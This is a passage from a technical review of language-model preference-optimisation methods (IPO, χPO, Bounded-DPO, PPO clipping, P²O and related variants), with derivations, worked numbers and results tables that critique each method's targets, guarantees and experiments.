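IPO also responds less sharply than DPO to disagreement between people. If 80% of people choose one response, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-odds of that response over the other rise by (2 × 0.8 − 1)/(2β) from the reference model, or 3 nats at β = 0.1. That multiplies the odds by about 20, compared with about a million under DPO.

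The losses also differ in how steep they are away from the target. IPO's slope starts at −10, compared with −0.05 for DPO, so the two need very different learning rates under plain SGD. Beyond the target, both IPO and the smoothed loss pull a pair back, but IPO's slope grows in proportion to the overshoot, while the smoothed loss's slope never exceeds 0.01.

### Objections to a uniform target

IPO gives easy and hard pairs the same target. If each pair has a single label, a pair in which one summary is slightly clearer and a pair in which one summary is gibberish both get a target of 5 nats. Such a label gives DPO no more information, but in a run of ordinary length, DPO tends to produce larger margins for pairs whose summaries the model can easily tell apart, and IPO's target removes that variation.

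IPO can also reach zero loss on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly, because the margin measures change from the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, a margin of 5 nats leaves the rejected response 15 nats ahead, or about 3 million times more likely.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the KL-regularised objective trades off people's preferences against closeness to the reference model, and here the reference term is large enough to outweigh the preferences. Raw sequence probabilities also depend heavily on length. If every token has probability 0.5, a response that is 50 tokens longer has a log-probability about 35 nats lower, whatever its quality. The objection matters most when the two responses have similar lengths and the reference model has learned something wrong.

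The third objection concerns several responses to the same prompt. If the only comparisons are that people prefer A to B and B to C, IPO can meet both targets exactly by scoring A 5 nats above B and 10 above C. Adding a comparison in which A beats C introduces another 5-nat target, which conflicts with the first two. The total loss is then lowest when the neighbouring gaps are 3.3 nats and the gap between A and C is 6.7, so adding a label that agrees with the existing ranking moves the scores closer together.

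IPO's definition of reward explains the result. Against a random draw from all three responses, A wins 83% of the time, B 50% and C 17%, and dividing the differences by β gives these gaps. In general, if people compare every pair of n responses, the gap between best and worst is (n − 1)/(nβ), which never exceeds 10 nats at β = 0.1. If they compare only adjacent responses in the ranking, the gap is (n − 1)/(2β), which is 45 nats for ten responses at the same β. A finite target for each pair therefore does not guarantee a small margin between responses that nobody compared directly.

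### Targets that vary between pairs

Reward distillation answers two of these objections by taking each pair's target from a reward model. Its loss is

(βΔ − [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])²

which is zero when the margin equals the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives a target of 2 nats, and a gap of 3 gives 30. Easy and hard pairs now have different targets. Adding a comparison between A and C no longer causes a conflict, because the reward gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C.

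The drawback of distillation is that developers have to train the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid, and that model's mistakes become exact targets. The targets are also only as moderate as the model's scores, so the underfitting that Azar and colleagues described helps here. Developers can also squash the scores into a fixed range, and if that range is 1, no target would exceed 10 nats. Distillation does not help with the misordered pair, because its target still measures change from the reference model.

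Adaptive margins are a related reply, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on them. The paper starts from SimPO, which drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. SimPO subtracts a fixed margin inside the sigmoid, which encourages a larger gap between scores, but the loss still has no finite optimum. AlphaDPO, a variant, brings back the reference model to adjust the margin for each pair. In the paper's comparison, AlphaDPO beat SimPO on all four models, by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. This supports varying the margin between pairs but does not test finite targets.

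### A ratio between −1 and 1

ξ-DPO itself does have a finite target. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method defines a ratio

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

Both averages are negative or zero, so m always lies between −1 and 1, and a developer picks a target ξ in that range. The loss is the square of LeakyReLU(ξ − m), where LeakyReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Pairs below the target get a squared loss like IPO's, while the loss barely pulls pairs above it back down. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the denominator rescales the gradient without changing its direction.

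ξ-DPO has no reference model, so any pair that reaches a positive target has the preferred response ranked above the rejected one per token. Dropping the reference model therefore answers the objection about misordered pairs, but it also removes the penalty for drifting away from that model.

A bounded ratio can still require extreme probabilities. At ξ = 0.35, one of the values that Fan and colleagues used, the rejected response's average log-probability must be about 2.1 times as negative as the chosen one's. If tokens in the chosen response have a typical probability of 0.5, those in the rejected response must fall to about 0.24. Over 200 tokens, the log-probabilities of the two responses would differ by 149 nats. At ξ = 0.9, another of their values, the typical rejected token would need a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

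Fan and colleagues set ξ from the ratios that the initial model gives to the training pairs. They used the 95th percentile for datasets in which a strong reward model had distinguished responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th percentile for datasets built with a weaker reward model. The median ratio was about zero in all four datasets, so the initial models preferred the chosen response about half the time.

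The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. Llama 3 appears twice because the team trained it on two datasets, the second built with the stronger reward model.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, second dataset | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
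| AlphaDPO | 46.6 | 58.7 | 32.3 | 73.4 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 | 57.5 | 33.2 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat DPO everywhere, but much of that lead comes from changes that SimPO had already made. Its advantage over SimPO was between 1.9 and 3.3 points. On a task where models write database queries, which has checkable answers, the two were almost level at 69.0% and 68.7%. IPO did worse than DPO on three of the four models, so the results don't favour finite targets in general.

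Tests on the second Llama 3 dataset give a reason to prefer a loss that stops pushing pairs once they reach the target over one that pulls them back. When Fan and colleagues removed LeakyReLU, so that the squared loss pulled pairs back from beyond the target, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% the model scored before preference training. A plain ReLU, which removes the pull entirely, scored 57.2%. The collapse does not carry over directly to IPO, because IPO's pairs all start at Δ = 0, below their target, whereas 5% of pairs in this dataset started above theirs.

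Setting the target too high was just as harmful. Raising ξ from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the win rate to 19.2% and made the model's output repetitive, while lowering it to the 90th reduced the win rate by only about one point. On the Mistral dataset, where the higher percentile worked best, lowering ξ to the 95th reduced the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%.

### χPO's stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty. Even with bounded rewards, this penalty allows the probability of a single response to grow by a factor of up to e^(R/β). Their method, χPO, changes the penalty but keeps the Bradley-Terry model.

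Write ρ for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KL penalty charges the average of log ρ over the model's own responses, while a χ² penalty charges the average of ρ itself, up to constants. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 1,000 to the second. A pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the step in DPO's derivation that recovers the reward from the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore use both penalties together. The reward then equals, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt,

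β(ρ + log ρ)

where DPO has β log ρ. This added linear term is the change to what they call the link function. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's gives a new preference logit:

β(Δ + ρ_w − ρ_l)

Suppose that β = 0.1 and only the chosen response's probability changes. For the predicted preference to reach 0.99, that probability must rise by a factor of about 43, compared with 9 × 10¹⁹ under DPO. If only the rejected response's probability changes, the linear term barely reduces the required change, and the log-probability must still fall by about 45 nats. The optimal policy has the same asymmetry. With R = 1, a response's probability can rise by a factor of up to roughly 1 + R/β = 11 but fall by a factor of up to about 22,000.

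χPO also clips the preference logit to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible true reward and the smallest is zero. With R_max = 1, the predicted preference cannot exceed 0.88, and the gradient for a pair vanishes once Δ + ρ_w − ρ_l reaches 20. The clip therefore gives every pair a stopping point, even with unanimous labels. True rewards differ by at most R_max, so it leaves room for every genuine preference. It also removes the gradient at the other end, so a pair that falls below −2R_max gets no correction.

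### The coverage guarantee

The theory behind χPO concerns how well the data cover the responses that a model might learn to write. The coverage coefficient C of any comparison policy π* is the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π*. A policy that always gives one response, which the reference model writes half the time, has C = 2. If the reference model writes that response one time in a million, C is a million and the data contain little information about that response.

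The proof begins with the fitted reward. Given n comparisons of responses from the reference model, the fitted reward differences have a small mean squared error, E, on responses of that kind. For another policy whose χ² divergence from the reference is D, the average error is at most about √((1 + D)E). A policy far from the reference can therefore look much better than it is. Huang and colleagues then show that the trained policy maximises its own implicit reward minus the combined penalty. This means that the possible overestimate comes with a deduction of βD. A square root grows more slowly than a straight line, so the overestimate minus the deduction stays below roughly √E + E/β however large D becomes. The total shortfall against π* is then at most about

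√(C·E) + βC + E/β

The second term is the cost of too much caution and grows with β, while the third is the cost of overoptimisation and shrinks with it. Choosing β to balance them gives a shortfall of order

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where |Π| is the number of candidate models, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward that any candidate can produce between two responses. In principle, one could discard every candidate that exceeds 2R_max and set V_max to that value. Nobody can filter language models this way in practice, so the clip stands in for the filtering. Huang and colleagues expect it to improve results, but their theorem still assumes a finite V_max.

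The guarantee means that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference model gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. It also gives two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the model class allows either to be the good one. With n = 1,000, neither rare response appears in the data about 14% of the time, and training may then settle on the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy then gives the bad response 96% of the time, while the χPO policy gives it 0.5% of the time. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not fix examples of this kind.

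The guarantee is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much data a developer needs. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of e^(2R_max). That square is about 55 for R_max = 1 and about 100 million for R_max = 4.6. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model and note that earlier guarantees share it. The best β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy if preferences can be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

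### χPO on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and summaries, using a language model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
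| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when a developer trains for too long or sets β too low, and at β = 0.005 only χPO produces a usable model. χPO still lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05, so it does not eliminate overtraining. The same β gives χPO a stronger total penalty, which partly explains why its models stayed closer to the reference. The fairest comparison uses each method's best setting, where the two are about equal, so on this evidence χPO's benefit is a wider range of safe settings.

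The same penalty works with a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that replaces ρ in the penalty with ρ/(1 + ηρ), which cannot exceed 1/η. This removes V_max from the guarantee, so the bound no longer depends on filtering or clipping.

### When the data come from other models

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that this is often false. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot obtain. The ratio ρ then measures distance from the wrong distribution. A response can be rare under the reference model but common in the data, or the reverse.

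The PEPO method splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model for each, using a DPO loss with a slightly shifted sigmoid. When generating text, PEPO bases a response's probability on the lowest value that any member of the ensemble gives it, after an adjustment for each member, so a response needs support from all of them. PEPO uses disagreement between members, instead of the χ² penalty, as a sign that the data are sparse.

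The analysis also restricts the candidate policies to those with

|βΔ| ≤ 2R_max

for every pair of responses. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, no margin can exceed 20 nats in either direction. This is the same number as in χPO's clip, but it works differently. The clip makes the loss flat for training pairs beyond the limit, and the model may still drift past it. PEPO's restriction rules out such models altogether, including for responses that nobody compared. It keeps the implicit rewards finite so that the proof can go through.

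PEPO's guarantee covers only the tabular case, where there are finitely many prompts and responses and the model can set each probability separately. Generating a response can also be slow, because the exact method draws candidates from one member of the ensemble and rejects many when the members disagree. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Because PEPO combines an ensemble with a shifted loss, these gains are not evidence for the bound on margins.

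### Limiting the influence of the rejected response

χPO restricts how far a response's probability can rise, but lowering the rejected response's probability still pays. Bounded-DPO limits that incentive, with the aim of preventing likelihood displacement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = m·π(y_l|x) + (1 − m)·π_ref(y_l|x)

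where m now stands for a mixing weight between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. In terms of the ratios ρ, the preference logit becomes

β[log ρ_w − log(m·ρ_l + 1 − m)]

As the rejected response's probability falls to zero, the second logarithm approaches log(1 − m). With m = 0.5, lowering this probability can therefore contribute at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while DPO sets no limit on this contribution. The incentive to lower the probability also weakens as it falls. Once the rejected response is 100 times less likely than it was, the slope with respect to its log-probability is multiplied by about 0.01. In DPO, this factor is always 1.

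The mixture also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. Training starts with a preference logit of zero. If the loss on a pair never rises after that, log ρ_w must be at least log(m·ρ_l + 1 − m), and so

π(y_w|x) ≥ (1 − m)·π_ref(y_w|x)

With m = 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability. The condition is strong because real training mixes many pairs, and an update that lowers the loss on one pair can raise it on another.

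Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the Bounded-DPO loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of exactly 1 and the rejected one 0, so the method has no stopping point short of certainty. Reaching a predicted preference of 0.99 at β = 0.1 still takes 46 nats, and at least 45 of them must now come from the chosen response.

In training, the model may stay far from that optimum. Cho and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both responses became less likely and the model moved far from its reference. Under Bounded-DPO, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the KL divergence stayed low.

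The benchmark gains were small. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with the half-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the smaller model solved 30.0% of problems with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could shift a score by about two points. But chance is a less likely explanation for the smaller model's gains, because Bounded-DPO beat DPO on both benchmarks at every mixing weight they tried with that model.

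## The case for limiting each update

IPO, χPO and Bounded-DPO change what the objective rewards. Another approach keeps the objective and limits how far the model can move in one update. A gradient is accurate only near the model where it was computed, so a large step can give a worse result than the gradient predicts, even when the objective is sound. On this view, an infinite optimal margin is tolerable because a run ends after a fixed number of steps and only has to stay stable until then.

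Developers can limit an update in two places. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes ratio clipping, which acts on a probability ratio inside the loss, from gradient clipping, which acts on the gradient itself.

### PPO's clipped objective

In each round of PPO, a frozen snapshot of the model, π_old, writes a batch of responses, and the developer then takes several gradient steps on that batch. After the first step, the responses no longer come from the model in training, and each further step makes them less representative. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO because repeated steps on one batch often produced destructively large updates. An earlier method, TRPO, limited the average KL divergence between the snapshot and the updated model, but the constrained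 problem was complicated to solve. PPO builds the limit into the objective, so an ordinary optimiser can handle it.

The objective needs two numbers for each token. The advantage A says how much better the token turned out than the model's average continuation from the same point, following the definition that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give. The ratio is

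ρ = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

χPO's ratio had the reference model in the denominator. Here the denominator is the snapshot, which the developer replaces every round. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, notes that the two usually coexist: the KL penalty ties the model to its original version, while the clip follows the latest snapshot.

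PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual values of ε. The minimum produces four cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value for this token | What the token's own gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | At most 1 + ε | ρA | Raises its probability |
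| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A, a constant | Nothing |
| Negative | At least 1 − ε | ρA | Lowers its probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A, a constant | Nothing |

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the snapshot gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the token has a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising its probability to 0.6 and no further. If the advantage is negative, the reward for lowering it stops at 0.4. The gradient vanishes only when the probability has already moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favors. If a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.3, its ratio is 0.6, well outside the range, but it still gets its full gradient, so training can raise its probability again.

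That recovery depends on the minimum. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) clipped the ratio without the minimum, so tokens outside the range on either side lost their gradient, and found that the method performed extremely badly. The minimum also makes the objective pessimistic by keeping it from exceeding the unclipped value ρA. The drawback of clipping is that PPO discards the affected tokens' gradients, which some later methods keep.

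### Why ratios leave the range

The clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside the range, but it does not guarantee that the ratio stays inside. A single step can move a token's ratio from inside the range to far outside it, because the clip has no effect until the ratio has left the range. Even after a token's own gradient becomes zero, the optimiser's momentum and the gradients of other tokens, which share the same parameters, can keep pushing its ratio outward.

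Wang and colleagues proved that a clipped token moves further past the limit whenever the overall gradient points in that direction. In a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, even though the upper limit was 1.2.

Even when the sampled token's ratio stays inside the range, the rest of the distribution can change a lot. Suppose the snapshot gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the batch contains only the first. An update to 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 leaves the sampled ratio at 1 but nearly eliminates the third token. As that token's probability approaches 0, the KL divergence from the snapshot to the new model grows without bound. Wang and colleagues prove this result in general. Their method, Truly PPO, applies the clip when the KL divergence gets too large and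 reverses the objective's slope beyond that point to pull the model back. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also warns that PPO's clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

### How much the clip helps

The original evidence for the clip is strong but comes from robotics. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, compared with 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did much worse than a random one. Each run lasted a million timesteps, so the scores reflect both how fast each method learned and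 how well it would eventually perform.

Language models start preference training from a much better position than a randomly initialised robot controller. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this makes large, erratic updates rare. They trained models with and without the clip and found no meaningful difference in learning. In their PPO runs, the clip was active less than 5% of the time on average. They attribute this to slow changes in the model from one round to the next, which keep most ratios near 1 anyway.

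These results are compatible because the clip only matters when a developer takes enough steps, or large enough ones, to move the ratios. With one gradient step per batch, the clip has no effect, because the developer computes the gradient at ρ = 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope, and then takes a new snapshot. Lambert describes an exception in systems that generate text with one piece of software and train with another, as many do. If π_old comes from the generating software, small numerical differences between the two can move the ratio away from 1 before any training step.

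### Clipping the length of the gradient

The gradient can be large even when the probability ratio ρ is in range. A token that PPO has not clipped contributes ρ · A · ∇log π, so a token with a very large advantage A can dominate a batch even at ρ = 1. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore clips the product ρA instead of ρ. On mathematics benchmarks, this method's best observed accuracy was 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points higher than PPO's. Those tasks have checkable answers, so the gain may not carry over to preference labels.

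Gradient-norm clipping is cruder and far more general. With g for the gradient of the whole batch, ‖g‖ for its length and G for a threshold, the optimiser receives

g · min(1, G/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping leaves a gradient shorter than G unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length G, keeping its direction. Under plain SGD with learning rate η, no step can then move the parameters by more than ηG, but the resulting change in the probabilities depends on how sensitive the model is to the parameters that changed.

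The effect of a clipping threshold also depends on the objective. At β = 0.1, IPO's initial slope is 200 times as steep as DPO's, so a threshold that DPO's gradients seldom reach may clip the gradients of nearly every IPO batch. Clipping then removes much of the difference in step size between the two losses.

Under AdamW and its predecessor Adam, clipping that shrinks every batch by the same factor has almost no effect, for the same reason that β cancels in Kruzhilov's analysis. Clipping matters mainly for unusual batches. Suppose a parameter's gradient is normally 1 and a single batch produces 100. With common settings (averaging weights of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.999 for its square), the parameter's next step is about 3.3 times its usual size. The optimiser divides by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, and the unusual batch inflates that estimate for a long time, so fifty steps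 later the parameter still moves at only a third of its normal rate. Clipping the unusual batch to a length near the normal one avoids both the oversized step and the slowdown.

### Small steps towards the same optimum

Both kinds of clipping leave the objective's optimum unchanged. Gradient-norm clipping multiplies the gradient by a positive number, so the clipped gradient is zero only where the original gradient is zero. PPO's clip has no effect at the start of a round, so clipped training would also settle at any model where unclipped training would settle.

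Small changes therefore accumulate. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, a margin of 46 nats lowers the rejected word's probability from one half to about 10⁻²⁰. If every round lowered that probability by the full 20% that ε = 0.2 permits, this would take about 200 rounds. As long as the ratio stays in range, the clip sets a minimum number of rounds for reaching an extreme probability, but the developer decides how many rounds to run.

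Clipping can even make the final probabilities more extreme when people disagree and the developer clips each example separately, as private training requires. If 80% of people choose y_w for a pair and β = 0.1, the margin settles at 14 nats without clipping. If the developer limits the slope from each label to 0.02, clipping cuts the dissenting labels' slopes near the old optimum from about 0.08 to 0.02, while the majority's slopes, already about 0.02, hardly change. The margin then grows until the two sides balance at 29 nats, where the predicted preference is 0.95. Clipping the average gradient of a large mixed batch has a much weaker effect because the opposing labels largely cancel before the clip applies.

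### Proximal Preference Optimization

DPO has no clip of its own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, argue that this is why DPO drifts when developers make several passes over the same preference data. Their method, P²O, adds a PPO-style ratio to the DPO loss. Write h for a response's implicit reward, so that DPO's preference logit is h_w − h_l. P²O weights each reward by the ratio ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), which now covers the whole response, and computes a second version with clipped ratios:

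M = ρ_w h_w − ρ_l h_l

M_clip = clip(ρ_w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) h_w − clip(ρ_l, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) h_l

The loss on a pair uses the smaller of the two, which is the pessimistic choice, and adds a KL penalty with weight λ:

−log σ(min(M, M_clip)) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For each batch, the algorithm saves a snapshot of the model and then takes K gradient steps, optionally stopping early if the ratios move too far from 1. The clip is meant to limit movement within a batch, and the KL penalty is meant to limit drift over the whole run. When K = 1, the clip has no effect, for the same reason as in PPO.

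PPO's reason for clipping does not transfer easily to P²O. PPO's responses and advantages come from the snapshot, so they go stale as the model changes. DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset that the snapshot did not generate, and the DPO gradient on a pair is correct whatever the model's current parameters. P²O therefore has no stale samples to correct, and stability is the only argument for limiting its updates.

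Applying the ratio to whole responses also makes the range tight. At ε = 0.15, the value Liu and colleagues use, a response can become at most 15% more likely per snapshot before it leaves the range. That is 0.14 nats in total, or an average of about 0.0014 nats per token for a 100-token response. PPO applies the ratio to each token, so at ε = 0.2 a single token can gain 0.18 nats, about 130 times that average.

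The allowance per token shrinks further as responses get longer. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning. There, the method GSPO avoids it by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. The same change to P²O would allow 0.14 nats per token regardless of response length.

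### The gradient of a clipped pair

Liu and colleagues say that a pair outside the range contributes no gradient, as in PPO. Differentiating their loss gives a different answer. PPO's advantage is a fixed number, so once the clip replaces ρ with a constant, nothing in the term depends on the model. In P²O, the implicit reward h takes the advantage's place, and h is itself a function of the model. If the chosen response exceeds the range, its clipped term is (1 + ε)h_w, whose gradient is

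(1 + ε) β ∇log π(y_w|x)

At ε = 0.15, this is 1.15 times the corresponding factor in DPO. The paper's gradient formula also gives the clipped ratio here, which contradicts the statement in the text that the contribution is zero.

The unclipped term behaves even less like DPO. Write ℓ for log(π/π_ref), so that h = βℓ. Since both ρ and h depend on the model, the gradient of ρh is

ρ(1 + ℓ) β ∇log π(y|x)

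Liu and colleagues derive the factor (1 + ℓ) but ignore it because it is close to 1 when the model is near its reference. But over a whole response, ℓ can easily reach several nats. The table compares the multipliers on β ∇log π(y_w|x) for the chosen response. It leaves out the sigmoid weight, which all the losses share in some form, and keeps the rejected response's ratio at 1.

| Chosen response compared with the reference | Ratio to the snapshot | DPO | P²O as the text describes it | P²O from differentiating the loss |
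|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 nats more likely | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 nats more likely | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 2 nats less likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second row shows a feedback loop in which training pushes the chosen response's probability up harder as that probability rises. The clip reduces this push to roughly DPO's level but doesn't stop it. The last row shows a worse problem, because once the chosen response's log-probability falls more than 1 nat below its value under the reference model, the multiplier turns negative and training lowers it further, which would aggravate likelihood displacement. For the rejected response, the unclipped term may help, since it pushes the log-probability back up after a fall of more than 1 nat.

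An implementation could treat the ratios as constants when computing gradients. That would remove the factor (1 + ℓ), but the clipped gradient would still be 1.15 times DPO's factor.

### P²O's guarantees

The first guarantee is a bound on drift. If the ratio of every response in the dataset stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, Liu and colleagues state that

KL(π ‖ π_old) ≤ ε²/(1 − ε) + O(ε³)

or about 0.026 nats at ε = 0.15. A bound of this size does hold if the condition covers every response the model could write, since the KL divergence is at most the snapshot's average of (ρ − 1)², which cannot exceed ε². But a preference dataset typically contains two responses per prompt, both of them extremely improbable as exact texts. Suppose the snapshot writes either of two other responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model could shift almost entirely to the first, a divergence of about 0.5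 nats, without any change to the ratios in the dataset. The loss also does nothing to guarantee the condition, for the reasons that Wang and colleagues gave for PPO.

According to another theorem, any model within the range does at least as well as the snapshot on the DPO objective, up to an error proportional to ε². This can't be right as stated, because a model can move in the wrong direction and stay within the range. For example, if an update starts from the reference model with β = 0.2 and makes the chosen response 10% less likely and the rejected one 10% more likely, the objective falls by about 0.02, roughly 900 times the permitted error.

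Liu and colleagues also argue that reusing a batch for K steps reduces gradient noise as if the batch were K times larger, until the clip's bias outweighs the gain. The best K is then proportional to 1/ε, which they put at about 6.7 for ε = 0.15. The argument assumes that gradients from repeated steps on the same pairs are nearly independent. Training on the same eight pairs three times adds no new data, so it may fit those pairs more closely but cannot average out their peculiarities.

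### The PKTO variant

PKTO applies the same clip to KTO, a method that scores each response separately against a baseline instead of comparing the two responses in a pair. The baseline z measures how much the chosen responses in the current batch have gained in log-probability on average. PKTO replaces the rewards with

u_w = h_w − z and u_l = z − h_l

so a chosen response earns credit only for gaining more than the average. As the model drifts from its reference, z rises too, which is meant to stop the rewards from inflating. In P²O's gradient, subtracting z brings the factor that multiplies the chosen response's push closer to 1, so the baseline may weaken the feedback loop.

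The published loss appears to contain a sign error. It subtracts ρ_l u_l instead of adding it, which would reward an increase in the rejected response's probability. With a plus sign, setting z to zero recovers P²O, as described in the paper. PKTO also allows separate weights for chosen and rejected responses, but both are 1 in the reported settings, so the experiments don't test that feature.

### What the experiments found

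Liu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 (125 million parameters), GPT-2-medium (355 million) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They took only 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from each of three preference datasets. Accuracy is the percentage of evaluation pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

| Model | Dataset | DPO | IPO | KTO | P²O | PKTO |
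|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | HH-RLHF | 58 | 48 | 59 | 62 | 63 |
| GPT-2 | UltraFeedback | 50 | 45 | 48 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-2 | Orca | 80 | 59 | 69 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-2-medium | HH-RLHF | 57 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-2-medium | UltraFeedback | 43 | 41 | 38 | 43 | 51 |
| GPT-2-medium | Orca | 77 | 59 | 65 | 63 | 80 |
| Llama 3.2 | HH-RLHF | 62 | 62 | 60 | 66 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 | UltraFeedback | 42 | 35 | 34 | 46 | 47 |
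| Llama 3.2 | Orca | 80 | 70 | 77 | 73 | 80 |

Each figure comes from 100 evaluation pairs, so its sampling error is about 5 points, larger than most of P²O's leads over DPO. DPO beats P²O on Orca by 14 points with GPT-2-medium and by 7 with Llama 3.2, although the paper says that P²O and PKTO take the top two places in all nine comparisons. Averaged over those comparisons, P²O scores 61.7 and DPO 61.0.

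PKTO does better, averaging 64.7 and beating DPO in eight comparisons and tying in the ninth. This consistency is some evidence in its favor, but the three models share the same evaluation data, and PKTO differs from DPO in its baseline as well as its clip. On UltraFeedback, most of the scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models learned very little about that dataset's preferences from these runs.

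P²O also received more training in the comparison. All methods made two passes over the data, but P²O took three gradient steps per batch, so with the published settings it made about three times as many updates as DPO. Testing whether P²O can handle data reuse that makes DPO fail would require running DPO for the same number of updates.

With GPT-2 on HH-RLHF, the new methods drifted less from the reference model than DPO and KTO did. The KL divergence per token was 0.41 for PKTO and 0.87 for P²O, against 1.13 for DPO and 2.76 for KTO. IPO, which has a finite target and no clip, drifted about as little as P²O, at 0.87, but its accuracy was only 49%. P²O's loss also includes a KL penalty, which helps reduce drift and which DPO's loss lacks.

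P²O's drift suggests that its ratios routinely left the range. If each of the run's 100 or so snapshots had added at most 0.14 nats, the total would have been at most 14 nats per response, or 0.14 per token for a 100-token response. The measured drift was six times that. Very short responses could also explain the gap, but that is less likely.

### The ablations
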